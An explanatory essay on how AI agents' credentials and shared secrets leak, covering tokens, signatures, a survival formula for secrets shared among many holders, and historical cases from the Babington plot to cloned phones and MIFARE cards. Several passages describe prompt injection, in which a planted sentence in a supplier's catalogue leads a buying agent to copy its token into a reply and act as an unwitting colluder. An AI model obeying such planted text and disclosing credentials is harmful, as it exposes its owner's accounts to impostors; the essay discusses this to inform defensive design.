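# Secret Identifiers and Authentication Keys Among AI Agents: How They Leak and How to Make Them Last

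## What identifies an AI agent and what can be stolen

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, for a person, an organisation or another agent. It may search a database, send an email, run code or place an order. Many of these actions pass through a service run by somebody else, who needs a way to tell whose request it is. Operators of such services have long identified people by passwords and fingerprints, and ordinary programs by keys stored in configuration files. Agents now use many of the same methods. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. The analysis did not count agents separately, but it gives an idea of how many credentials software already holds.

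### Names, proof and permission

Suppose a small company's buying agent orders forty boxes of paper from a wholesaler's selling agent. The order includes the company's account number, 0417. This number is an identifier. It identifies the agent the order concerns but doesn't prove who sent it, since anyone who has seen an old invoice can type it. Authentication is the check that the party ordering as 0417 is who it claims to be. The password, token, key or certificate that the agent uses to pass this check is its credential. Authorisation then determines what 0417 may do, such as whether it can order forty boxes on credit or only ten.

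*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out these ideas for human users. NIST's *Glossary* adds that an identifier must never belong to two entities in the same context. For agents, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats authorisation as the central question for any service and authentication as the way to establish the "who" needed to answer it. Because the two are separate, a thief who passes authentication still gets only what authorisation allows, so a limit of ten boxes caps the loss on each order even when the identity check has failed completely.

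South points out that when an agent acts for a person, the service has to authenticate both the agent software and the person who gave it permission. Delegation means passing limited authority from a person or agent to another agent, but many users skip it. If the company's purchasing manager lends the agent her password, the wholesaler's records show her placing the order, and a thief who copies the password can do everything she is allowed to do. South recommends replacing this kind of impersonation with delegated authority, so that the agent remains identifiable as an agent.

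An issuer creates a credential, a holder uses it and a verifier checks it. In the example, the issuer is an identity service run by the buyer's company, the holder is the buyer's agent and the verifier is the seller's agent. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* describes three similar roles for people, with a digital wallet as the holder. Smaller set-ups often combine the issuer and verifier. If the seller both issues and checks credentials, a single break-in exposes both functions.

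### A token, a shared secret and a signature

The simplest proof the buyer's agent can offer is a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who has a copy of it. The issuer generates a long random string and gives it to the agent, which attaches it to every order. The seller's agent looks the string up, or asks the issuer about it, and accepts the order. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for using such tokens, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without demonstrating that it holds a cryptographic key. A thief who copies one message therefore has the token and can place new orders as 0417, for other goods and to another address, until the token expires or somebody cancels it.

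An intruder who breaches the verifier, in this case the wholesaler, can steal every customer token it keeps in readable form. A careful wholesaler stores only a hash of each token, a value that a computer can easily calculate from the token but cannot feasibly turn back into it. Hashing protects the stored file, but an intruder who stays inside the system can still read the tokens as orders come in.

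A shared secret is a value known to both the party that proves its identity and the party that checks it. If the buyer's agent simply sends the secret, as a person sends a password, an eavesdropper gains as much as from a token. The alternative is a challenge-response protocol, which NIST defines for shared secrets and private keys alike. The seller's agent sends a fresh random number *n*. The buyer's agent combines it with the secret *k* and, in a sensible design, with the text of the order *m*, and returns

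r = H(k, n, m)

where H is a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The seller's agent also holds *k*, repeats the calculation and compares the results. A thief who copies the whole exchange has a valid response to a challenge that will not come again, for an order that the seller has already received.

This holds only if *k* is hard to guess, because the thief can try candidate secrets on their own computer until one reproduces *r*. NIST measures unpredictability as entropy, in bits, and a secret with *b* bits takes about 2^(b−1) guesses on average. A random six-digit code has about 20 bits, so guessing it takes about half a million attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in less than a second. A random 128-bit key is infeasible to guess.

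A shared secret is also vulnerable at the wholesaler's end, because the wholesaler must keep *k* itself, or something that serves equally well, to repeat the calculation. NIST lists theft from the issuer or the verifier among the threats to shared secrets. Anyone who steals the file of these secrets can order in the name of every customer. A dishonest employee of the wholesaler could do the same, so a correct response doesn't prove that the buyer placed the order if the buyer later denies it.

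Signatures remove the need for that file. The buyer's agent has a private key that signs and a public key that lets anyone check the signature. The private key is hard to compute from the public one. The issuer publishes a certificate that ties the public key to account 0417. For each order, the agent signs the challenge and the text, which shows that it holds the private key without sending it. This is called proof of possession. A thief who copies a message can't use it to sign anything else, but he may be able to send the same order again. NIST's definition of a digital signature expressly excludes protection against such replay, so an order for forty boxes could be filled twice unless the signed text includes the fresh challenge or a number that the seller accepts only once.

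A thief who breaches the verifier gets a list of public keys, which he could have gotten by asking. An intruder who can also change the list could put his own public key next to 0417. That would deceive only this wholesaler, and it would leave an altered record.

### Why human methods transfer badly

An AI agent has no body, so it cannot be identified by a fingerprint or a face. Even for people, NIST accepts these only in combination with a physical device, so the agent's case lacks only the evidence that a particular individual was present when the device was used.

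Exact copying does more damage. Otsuka and colleagues observe that anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run many instances of it at once, and that only hardware, such as a chip that will not release its key, can enforce the uniqueness of one instance. An agent's behaviour does not reliably identify it either. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so an unusual order does not prove that an impostor wrote it, and a copy of the agent will write typical orders.

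It is also unclear what a credential should identify. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process and the delegated authority. The buyer's agent may share its model with thousands of other customers of the same AI company, and in a busy week the buyer may run fifty processes with the same configuration. If all fifty use the same token, the wholesaler cannot tell which one sent a strange order, and cancelling the token stops them all. Otsuka and colleagues cite an outside source reporting that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (strings a program sends to access a service), while 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

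Unlike a person, who can memorize a password, an agent by default starts each session with no memory of the last. Its secret has to come from a file, a prompt or another service every time, so there is always a stored copy somewhere that a thief could find.

Much of this applies to any software, since a payroll program also has no fingerprints and its owner can run a hundred copies of it. Agents differ from other software because they handle secrets in the same text as their instructions. A conventional program moves a key along a path fixed by a programmer, and a stranger's email cannot redirect it unless the code has a fault. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request, web pages and attachments as one body of text, often including a credential, and uses all of it to produce its next action. South makes a related point about intent: older programs take button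 clicks and completed forms, whereas an agent may have to work out what its user wants from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice. A sentence planted in a supplier's catalogue can therefore lead the buyer's agent to copy its token into a reply. This is called prompt injection, where an agent follows text in material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its user.

Researchers disagree about how much identity infrastructure must be rebuilt for agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that designers cannot simply extend what exists for people and must start from first principles. South argues that existing standards work well inside a single organisation but may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or run without a user present. On theft specifically, South's view seems better supported, because a signature works the same way whether a phone or a server computes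 it.

An older edition of the NIST guidelines, in a copy hosted by OpenID Foundation Japan, assumes that the user is not colluding with the attacker. But an agent that has read the planted sentence can help the attacker as a colluder would, using a genuine credential, even though nobody has bribed it and its owner suspects nothing.

### Five leaks, and what survives them

Credentials leak in five ways. An eavesdropper may intercept a message. An intruder may breach an issuer or a verifier; an issuer breach is worse, because whoever controls the issuer can create new credentials, including false certificates in a signature-based scheme. An email, chat log or support ticket that contains a key or describes how the scheme works may leak. A holder may sell the credential or carelessly leave it in a public folder. An outsider may also persuade an agent to disclose the credentials it holds.

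Signatures protect better than tokens against interception and a breach of the verifier. But if the private key leaks through a chat log, an employee or an agent that can read it, the thief can sign as 0417, and signatures are then no safer than a token. The private key does have fewer chances to leak by accident, because no ordinary order requires anyone to send it.

Confidentiality means that a secret remains unknown to outsiders. Durability is how well a scheme still distinguishes the genuine party from an impostor after a stated leak, and how fast it recovers. A token that is valid for five years and sits in a well-guarded store has good confidentiality but poor durability, because a thief who intercepts one order can use the token for the rest of the five years. Shortening its life to five minutes makes it no harder to copy, but the copy soon becomes useless. NIST similarly distinguishes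 long-term authentication secrets from short-term ones, which are useful to an attacker only for a limited period. The definition of durability must specify the leak because a scheme can withstand one kind and fail under another. For example, a signature scheme is durable against theft of the verifier's files, but not against theft of the private key until somebody replaces that key.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

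A designer can try to hide the method as well as the key. The classic argument against depending on a secret method comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. By "secrecy" he meant that of the tables, code dictionaries and machines, expressly excluding the key. He argued that, even if no subordinate was suspected of taking bribes, a secret system known to too many people could be compromised at every engagement in which one of them took part. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

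Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) adopted the same rule as a mathematical assumption, which later writers shortened to "the enemy knows the system". He called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer must expect the system to be discovered eventually. He answered the objection that an attacker often does not know the method by noting that the choice of method can be counted as part of the key. If an attacker can list a thousand equally plausible methods, hiding the right one adds log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, about half as many as a six-digit code provides.

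Kerckhoffs and Shannon were writing about ciphers, but *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) extends the lesson to any security system: every secret is a potential source of breakage, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. Suppose the buyer's agent proves its identity by listing the goods in each purchase order from Z to A, and the seller's agent accepts any purchase order listed that way. The scheme has no key apart from the method, so in Shannon's terms it is a system with only one possible key, which has no secrecy against someone who knows the system. A thief who reads a few purchase orders may notice the pattern, and a former employee of the wholesaler already knows it. The rule will also be in the code or written instructions of every instance of the agents, making it the kind of widely shared secret that worried Kerckhoffs.

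Recovering from a leaked method is harder still, because the wholesaler and all its customers must change their software together, whereas a leaked key only has to be replaced. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that readers often forget that Kerckhoffs's third requirement includes letting correspondents change the key at will. Kerckhoffs thought this ability essential but warned against counting on it in the confusion of a long campaign. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher, and so did not need to break it, and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

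Agents can still keep their methods secret. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, whose remarks appear in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, considers secrecy a legitimate extra hurdle as long as nobody relies on it. He gives the example of the German Enigma machine. British codebreakers lost time because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors. The buyer's agent can therefore keep listing its goods backwards, provided that the seller's agent would still reject an impostor who did the same.

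## How secrecy decays as more agents hold the same secret

The paper buyer in the example may run fifty processes in a busy week, all with the same token for account 0417, and the token can leak from any of them. Kerckhoffs objected to secrets that too many people know, and a short calculation gives a rough idea of how many people that is.

### The survival formula

Let *p* be the probability that an agent holding a secret leaks it within a year, and assume for now that one agent's leak makes another's no more or less likely. A single agent keeps the secret for the year with probability 1 − p. Two agents both keep it with probability (1 − p)², three with (1 − p)³, and *n* agents with (1 − p)^n, where *n* now counts holders. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, builds up the same expression for human conspirators. For the secret to last *t* years, every agent has to keep it in every one of those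 years, so the probability that it survives is

S = (1 − p)^(nt) ≈ e^(−pnt)

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For a given p, the risk of a leak depends only on the number of holders multiplied by the number of years, so ten agents that hold a secret for a hundred years run the same risk as a thousand agents that hold it for one. Setting S to one half gives a half-life of ln 2/(pn) years, the time by which the secret is as likely to have leaked as not.

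The table uses p = 0.001 only as an illustration. At that value, an average holder leaks about once in a thousand years.

| Agents holding the secret | Chance that it survives one year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 69 years |
| 50 | 0.95 | 14 years |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 253 days |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 2.5 days |

The buyer's fifty processes look fairly safe for a year, but if the company never changes the token, the chance that it stays secret for ten years is only 0.61. Real holders also differ, so S is the product of their individual chances of keeping the secret, and one careless holder can outweigh hundreds of careful ones. A forgotten test server with a 50% chance of leaking within the year lowers S as much as 693 agents at p = 0.001.

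NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) suggests using a shared authentication key for less than two years. With 1,000 holders at p = 0.001, S falls to 0.14 by the end of the second year. Cryptomathic's *Overview of NIST Key Management Recommendations on Key Types and Crypto Periods*, a vendor's summary of NIST's advice, lists the number of copies of a key and the number of network nodes sharing it among the factors that affect how long the key should be used. The formula suggests that doubling the number of holders halves the secret's half-life.

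### One key per agent

Suppose the company grows to 1,000 agents, each as careful as before. Whether they share one secret or each have their own key, the expected number of leaks in a year is *pn*, or one, and the chance of at least one leak is 63%. But the first leak of a shared secret exposes all 1,000 identities, so the expected number of identities exposed during the year is about 632, compared with one if each agent has its own key.

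*Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) describes what goes wrong when a group shares one key. It covers TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections, in a mode where the parties receive a secret key beforehand. With a shared key, a successful check proves only that the other party belongs to the group, so any member can impersonate any other. Even without the key, an outsider who can redirect network traffic can connect a member to the wrong member, because both accept the same key. To exclude one member, the operator has to issue a new key to all the rest.

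Housley and colleagues therefore limit each key to two "logical nodes", one acting as client and one as server, unless the parties take other steps such as exchanging identifiers over the secured connection. A logical node can consist of many machines under common control, such as a server farm, so the buyer's fifty processes could arguably share one key as a single node, though they would still be fifty holders in the survival formula.

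Separate shared secrets become unwieldy when the agents also have to authenticate one another. Each pair of agents needs its own secret, and 1,000 agents form

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs. Every agent has to store 999 secrets, and when the company adds another agent it has to distribute 1,000 new ones. With key pairs, 1,000 agents need 1,000 private keys, one each, and publish the corresponding public keys. A thief who copies one agent's file of pairwise secrets can pose as that agent to everybody, and as anybody to that agent. A stolen private key lets him do only the former. The difference in numbers disappears when the agents have only one counterparty. A wholesaler whose 1,000 customers never deal with one another needs only 1,000 shared secrets, although it then has to guard the file that contains them.

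Giving every agent a key pair seems affordable. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which each agent has its own key pair and an identifier registered on a blockchain, where any verifier can look up the public key. To illustrate the scale such a system might face, the paper cites CrewAI, a platform for running teams of agents, which reports more than 60 billion agent runs in total. In trials on a test network, delays stayed within seconds and fees below one US dollar. A fee close to a dollar would be trivial for a buying agent that runs for months, but it could be a nuisance if the process lasts only ten minutes.

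### When every copy fails together

The comparison so far assumes that each holder leaks the secret independently, which is hard to defend for agents. Unlike fifty clerks who know a password, fifty copies of one model with the same instructions and tools have the same habits and weaknesses. A planted sentence that persuades one buying agent to reveal its key will probably persuade the others that read it.

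Let *q* be the yearly probability of an event that exposes the credentials of all the agents at once, in addition to the individual leaks. A secret that all of them share then survives with probability

S(shared) = (1 − q)^t (1 − p)^(nt)

and the separate key of any one agent with probability

S(own) = (1 − q)^t (1 − p)^t

Take q = 0.05, again only as an illustration, with p = 0.001 and 1,000 agents. The shared secret has a 0.35 chance of surviving one year, and an agent's own key has a 0.949 chance. Separate keys remove *n* from the second factor but don't change the first, because the common event exposes every key, however many there are. Even with separate keys, the common event raises the expected number of identities exposed in the year from one to 51. If the company could stop individual leaks altogether, that number would fall only to 50.

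The chance of losing every key changes far more. If 1,000 keys each had an independent 0.001 chance of leaking in a year, the chance of losing all of them that year would be 0.001^1000, or 10^−3000. With the common event, it is at least one in twenty.

For a given risk per holder, a shared secret is more likely to survive if failures hit all its holders together than if they hit each one independently. Suppose each holder has a 0.001 chance of leaking the secret in a year, all of it from events that affect every holder at once. The secret then survives the year with probability 0.999, however many agents hold it. Assuming independence would overstate the risk to this secret. If each agent held a separate key instead, the same assumption would greatly understate the chance of losing every key at once.

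Many secrets can also leak together for reasons other than a weakness in the model. A company might store 1,000 separate keys encrypted under a single "wrapping" key, and a thief who obtains the wrapping key can unlock them all. NIST advises limiting the number of keys that one wrapping key protects. An operator may also compute the individual keys from one main key. Housley and colleagues recommend deleting the main key afterwards where possible, since an attacker who finds it can repeat the computation. The issuer is another common point of failure. Xu and colleagues assume that the issuer and the party that creates the agents' keys do their work correctly, so their security claim doesn't cover a failure at either.

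Dividing the agents into groups limits the damage from some of these causes. If the company puts its keys in ten separate stores of 100, and each store fails independently with probability 0.05, the expected loss is still about 50 identities a year, but a single failure exposes 100 instead of 1,000. This does little against the planted sentence if all ten groups run the same model and read the same catalogue. Such a sentence would affect only the agents that read it, so treating *q* as all-or-nothing overstates the damage in many real incidents.

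### Grimes's estimate from human conspiracies

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* from real cases concerns people. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. He assumed that one leak by an insider, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the whole scheme, and that leaks arrive at random at a steady average rate. With *N* conspirators, his probability of exposure within *t* years is

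L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes calculated *p* from three exposed conspiracies by setting L to one half at the moment of exposure and solving the equation. For PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, he used 30,000 people and six years, which gave p = 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from African-American men with syphilis, gave 4.20 in a million from 6,700 people and 25 years. A scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI gave 245 in a million from 500 people and six years.

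Grimes used the lowest value to favour the conspirators. Even so, he calculated that a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A group that wanted to keep the risk below 5% for ten years could have no more than 1,257 members.

His equation gives large groups better odds of keeping a secret than the survival formula does. The chance of getting through one year without a leak is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of getting through *t* years should be that number raised to the power *t*. Grimes instead uses the yearly probability of a leak, φ, as the average number of leaks per year. A probability cannot exceed one, so in his model even a million people average at most one leak a year, and any secret has at least a 37% chance of lasting the first year. The two formulas agree closely when *pN* is small. For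 the moon landing, the survival formula reaches a 95% chance of a leak in 1.8 years, about half his figure.

Readers soon found a different mistake in how Grimes modelled groups that shrink as their members die. In his graphs, the probability that the secret had already come out rose for some years and then fell. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016), a commenter on the journal's website, pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that a cumulative probability cannot fall. The journalist Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, explained that Grimes's equation treated a group that had shrunk from 5,000 to 2,500 as if it had always had 2,500 members. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time. The results for groups of constant size, including the moon-landing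 figure, did not change.

The number of agents changes by the week, so the exponent should count holder-years. A company that runs 1,000 agents for six months and 500 for the next six accumulates 750 holder-years, which gives S = 0.47 at p = 0.001. Deleting the 500 copies slows the decay from then on but cannot undo an earlier leak.

The problems with Grimes's data are harder to fix. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could sample only failed conspiracies, because nobody can list the ones that succeeded. This would make his *p* too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the staff of whole institutions instead of the people in a position to find out, which would make *p* too low. Robbins says that the 30,000 for PRISM includes janitors, and that the true number might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the same calculation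 gives a *p* one hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought his generous head counts more than offset the bias in the sample. He may be right, but he had no data on undiscovered conspiracies to check this.

Grimes also had only three cases. In the same online discussion, Robbins argued that nobody could derive a general value of *p* from so few, and the paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none. Bauch has a point, but the highest estimate is 60 times the lowest, so the three hardly narrow the range. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) allows for a growing number of conspirators but reuses the lowest of these estimates, converted to a weekly rate.

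### From conspirators to software

Grimes's argument broadly applies to agents, since each additional holder adds risk and a single leak is enough to expose the secret. The assumption that one leak is enough fits credentials better than conspiracies. A leak exposes a conspiracy only if people believe it, and Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions to famous plots that changed few minds. A verifier, however, accepts a stolen bearer token as long as the token is still valid.

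Grimes's values of *p* do not carry over to AI agents. Ross, summarising the philosopher Brian Keeley, mentions conspirators who talk out of moral outrage, for a book deal or as part of a plea bargain, and others who carelessly leave evidence behind. Only the carelessness has an obvious counterpart in software. Agents also leak in ways that conspirators do not, since they routinely present the secret to others and may follow instructions in a stranger's email. For 1,000 agents, the chance that a shared secret leaks within a year is 0.4% at Grimes's lowest value, which an operator could reasonably ignore, and 22% at his highest, which an operator would have to act on.

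Even the number of holders, *n*, is uncertain. Robbins objected that conspirators can still leak a secret after they die, because their papers turn up in attics. A deleted agent can also leave its token in a log or a backup, so an operator should count stored copies as well as running processes. Few operators are likely to have a complete list of both.

Researchers have published counts of leaked agent credentials, but estimating *p* also requires the number of holder-years those leaks came from. A thousand leaks would mean *p* = 0.001 if they came from a million holder-years, and *p* = 0.1 if they came from ten thousand. The counts also leave out leaks that nobody noticed. To estimate *p*, researchers would have to follow a known set of agents for a known time. If a company watched 1,000 agents for a year and found no leaks, it could conclude with 95% confidence that *p* was below about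 0.003, provided that it would have noticed a leak and that the agents leak independently.

The common failure probability *q* is much harder to estimate, because a fleet of any size provides only one observation a year. By the same reasoning, ten years without a common failure would still be consistent with a *q* of 0.26.

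## Identification schemes broken by interception

The survival formula covers leaks by holders, but even if every holder is careful, an outsider may be able to copy what a party sends to identify itself. If an outsider intercepts each use with probability *i*, a signal that never changes stays secret through *u* uses with probability (1 − i)^u. For example, a buying agent that places 200 orders a day sends its token 73,000 times a year. If the risk of interception is one in 100,000 per order, a figure chosen only for illustration, the token has a 48% chance of getting through the year uncopied.

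### The Babington plot

In 1586 Mary, Queen of Scots, was a prisoner at Chartley Hall, and her keeper severely restricted her letters. *The Gallows Letter* (Bryson, 2022) describes how Sir Francis Walsingham, Elizabeth I's principal secretary, opened a channel between Mary and Anthony Babington, a Catholic gentleman who was plotting to have Elizabeth killed and Mary crowned. The letters travelled in beer barrels. Walsingham's codebreaker, Thomas Phelippes, opened, deciphered and resealed them, then sent them on.

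Babington could recognise a letter from Mary by the cipher they shared. He later signed a statement that it was the only one he had used in their correspondence. Such ciphers replaced letters of the alphabet with other letters, numbers or symbols, including signs of the zodiac, according to The National Archives' *Page of ciphers used by Mary Queen of Scots, c.1586*. Searchers found more than 100 ciphers among Mary's papers. Using many ciphers limits the damage when an outsider breaks one, but Phelippes had broken the one she shared with Babington. Anyone who can read messages in this kind of cipher can also write them, so he could now pose as Mary.

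On 17 July Mary wrote to Babington approving the plot, including the assassination. Before sending the letter on, Walsingham had several passages changed and a postscript added asking Babington to name the six men who were to kill Elizabeth. In the version given in Spartacus Educational's *The Babington Plot*, the forger, writing as Mary, says that knowing their names might allow her to give further advice.

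The National Archives' *Secretaries of State*, a catalogue of the state papers, notes that the historian Conyers Read dismissed the allegation that anyone forged or tampered with the plot papers. His dismissal can hardly apply to the postscript, because Walsingham mentioned it himself. On 3 August, having heard nothing more, Walsingham ordered Babington's arrest and wrote to Phelippes that he feared the postscript had made Babington suspicious. Phelippes had been reading the letters without either correspondent noticing, but the forgery risked alerting Babington, and Walsingham was worried about it within 17 days.

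The arrests ended the correspondence, so nothing replaced the cipher. The prosecutors still had to show that Mary had written the letter, which Babington had burned. They could not rely on the cipher as proof, since their own office had just forged a message in it. J. H. Pollen's collection, *Mary Stuart and the Babington Plot*, lists statements about the letter from Babington and from Mary's secretaries, Nau and Curll, in September 1586. Simon Singh, quoted by Spartacus Educational, concludes that weak encryption can be worse than none. Mary and Babington would presumably have written less openly if they had expected Walsingham to read their letters.

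### The Englandspiel

During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent human agents into occupied countries to organise sabotage and resistance. A radio operator proved his identity with his personal codes and a security check, a small agreed mark such as a deliberate mistake at a certain place in the message. The check was a second secret in case the Germans obtained the codes. If they captured the operator and forced him to transmit, he could leave out the mark to warn SOE.

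Malcher's *Dutch Resistance 1941-43* describes how the scheme failed in the Netherlands. SOE dropped a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, and a radio operator, Hubert Lauwers, to join a network that a double agent had already infiltrated. The Germans captured both men, along with Lauwers's radio and codes, and made him contact London. Lauwers tried to warn London, which replied by asking where it could drop another agent. The Independent reports that the Germans captured this agent, code-named Watercress, on arrival on 27 March 1942. London also radioed one operator that he should use his security checks, which revealed to the Germans that the checks existed.

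The German officer in charge, Hermann Giskes, called the operation the Englandspiel, or "England game". By April 1943 the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London. For about 15 months SOE's Dutch section planned a resistance movement and sent it agents and supplies, while the movement was largely under German control. The Germans captured more than 50 agents and executed most of them.

London had some reason to tolerate a missing check. Radio operators dropped letters, receivers misheard Morse code and clerks made mistakes in deciphering. Suppose that one genuine message in ten arrived without a readable check, that a captured operator always left it out, and that London initially put the chance of capture at 1%. After one missing check, the chance that the Germans had the operator would be

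0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09

After one missing check, a clerk who blamed bad reception would probably be right, since the chance of capture would be only 9%. After two it would be 50%, and after three, 91%. These figures assume that accidents are independent, but an operator who had forgotten his training would leave out the check every time, and London's reminder suggests that somebody there believed this had happened. Even a 9% chance of capture was a good reason to test the operator before dropping another agent to him.

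The economist van der Mandele attributes the failure to tunnel vision, the reluctance to consider alternatives to a favoured explanation. He adds that other SOE sections also missed signs that the enemy was operating their radios. Incompetence in the Dutch section therefore does not fully explain the failure. The section wanted its network to exist, and the people who had built the network were also judging the evidence against it.

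SOE's code expert, Leo Marks, eventually devised a test based on German operators' habit of ending messages with "HH", for "Heil Hitler". When a British operator signed off with "HH", the supposed Dutch agent immediately replied "HH". A real SOE operator would have been puzzled by the sign-off. Marks also replaced the memorised poems that agents used as keys with keys printed on silk, which agents could destroy after use. This protected old messages if the Germans captured an agent, but whoever held the unused keys could still use them. In 1944, Giskes's men ended the deception with a message mocking London for trying to do business in the Netherlands without their help.

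### Transponders that answered the enemy

Radar operators in the Second World War saw every aircraft as a similar spot on a screen. Air forces marked their own aircraft by fitting them with transponders, radio sets that reply automatically to a signal. This system was called identification friend or foe (IFF). The early British sets picked up a radar pulse, amplified it and sent it back. According to *A.P.1093D*, a British manual on radar, operators identified an echo as friendly when it grew at regular intervals. The crew could vary the width of the reply pulses as a simple code, in which a very wide pulse of about 25 microseconds meant distress.

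These transponders were meant to protect bombers from British guns, but they could not distinguish British interrogation signals from German ones. By the winter of 1943–44, German controllers were using the replies to pick out British bombers among the clouds of metal strips that the bombers dropped to confuse radar, which helped German fighters find them. The British did not know this at the time.

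Germany's own transponder, the Erstling, was more secure because it replied in Morse with a code that changed from day to day, according to the encyclopaedia article *FuG 25a Erstling*. An enemy who recorded one day's reply could not use it the next day to pass as German. But after examining a captured set, Royal Air Force (RAF) engineers built Perfectos, a device that triggered an Erstling and used its reply to work out the aircraft's direction and distance, whatever code the reply contained.

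RAF fighters were using Perfectos by November 1944. German losses rose quickly enough to arouse suspicion, and commanders told pilots to leave the Erstling off. Leaving it off protected the pilots from Perfectos but left their own side unable to identify them. German anti-aircraft crews already distrusted the system because its complexity often made it fail. A replacement, the Neuling, never came into operation.

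The Americans used the same weakness in Vietnam. US crews had missiles that could hit a target more than ten miles away, but no reliable way to tell whether the target was American. Harmer and Anderegg (2001) explain in *The Shootdown of Trigger 4*, an Air Force study, that by 1972 a few F-4 fighters carried Combat Tree, a system that interrogated the beacons on North Vietnamese MiGs. The MiGs carried these beacons so that their own ground controllers could track them. If a beacon replied, the American crew knew the aircraft was an enemy.

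Even so, crews had to be certain that no friendly aircraft was in front of them. On 29 July 1972, the crew of one F-4 used Combat Tree to follow a group of MiGs until their ordinary radar could lock on at about ten miles. They lost that group in a turn, unknowingly locked on to another, and asked a controller on a US ship whether it was hostile. The controller said it was, and they shot down a MiG. Some pilots later suspected that the crew had hit an American aircraft, Trigger 4. Harmer and Anderegg compared cockpit recordings and concluded that a MiG had shot down Trigger 4. The confusion shows that a correct answer is not enough if the verifier attaches it to the wrong party.

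The North Vietnamese probably came to suspect their beacons, but it is unclear when. Western air forces had to fix the same weakness in their own transponders. During the 1970s they gradually adopted the Mark XII system, which includes an encrypted mode. In this mode, the transponder replies only if the interrogator sends a valid coded challenge.

### Cloned phones and the SIM card

The first widespread mobile phone system in the Americas, which began service in 1983, identified each handset by the subscriber's phone number and an electronic serial number that the manufacturer assigned. The serial number had 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values, so one belonging to a paying customer would have been hard to guess. But the phone broadcast both numbers without encryption, so a thief could intercept them instead.

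Thieves with suitable radio receivers collected these pairs of numbers and programmed them into other handsets. The network then charged the calls to the original customer, who might learn of the fraud only when the next bill arrived. The US Federal Communications Commission had created the serial number to distinguish one device from another, and it worked for that purpose, but the networks mistakenly treated it as proof of a handset's identity. The wholesaler in the earlier example would make the same mistake by accepting any order with account number 0417 on it.

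By the 1990s cloning was so common that some companies asked customers to enter a PIN before making a call. But thieves could copy the PIN as easily as the serial number, because both were sent over an open radio link. Other companies used radio fingerprinting. Each transmitter starts up slightly differently because of small differences between its components, so the network could record a handset's pattern and reject a clone, which had the same numbers but a different transmitter. Copies of a stolen token have no such difference to detect, because they all consist of the same characters.

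The digital GSM standard dealt with the problem more directly. Each customer received a SIM card containing a secret 128-bit key, and the phone company kept a copy. When a phone connects, the network and the card run a challenge-response protocol with a random 128-bit challenge and a 32-bit response, so an eavesdropper can't reuse an intercepted response.

Many early GSM SIM cards used a secret algorithm, COMP128v1, that was weak enough for someone with physical access to a card to recover its key and make a duplicate. Later versions made cloning much harder. GSM also required the phone to prove its identity to the network but not the network to the phone, so an attacker with a false base station could pose as the phone company. The third-generation standard corrected this by making the phone check the network as well. There is no well-known way to clone one of these later cards just by listening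 to its radio traffic, but thieves can still try to steal the phone company's copy of the key, which is the usual weakness of a shared secret.

### The MIFARE Classic card

Philips, whose chip division later became NXP Semiconductors, launched the MIFARE Classic contactless card in 1994. Transport operators used it for London's Oyster card, Boston's CharlieCard and the Dutch OV-chipkaart. The card and the reader exchanged fresh challenges to prove to each other that they had the same key, so a thief could not just replay a recorded exchange, a protection that analogue phones lacked.

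The weakness of the MIFARE Classic card was its cipher, Crypto-1. The key had only 48 bits, so a computer that tried a billion keys a second would find the right one in about 39 hours on average, and faults in the cipher made faster attacks possible. The manufacturer kept Crypto-1 secret, which prevented outsiders from testing keys on an intercepted exchange until researchers reconstructed the cipher from the card itself and published it in 2008. An attacker who captured the exchange between a card and a reader could then recover the key, and with enough of the card's keys could copy the card or alter its contents.

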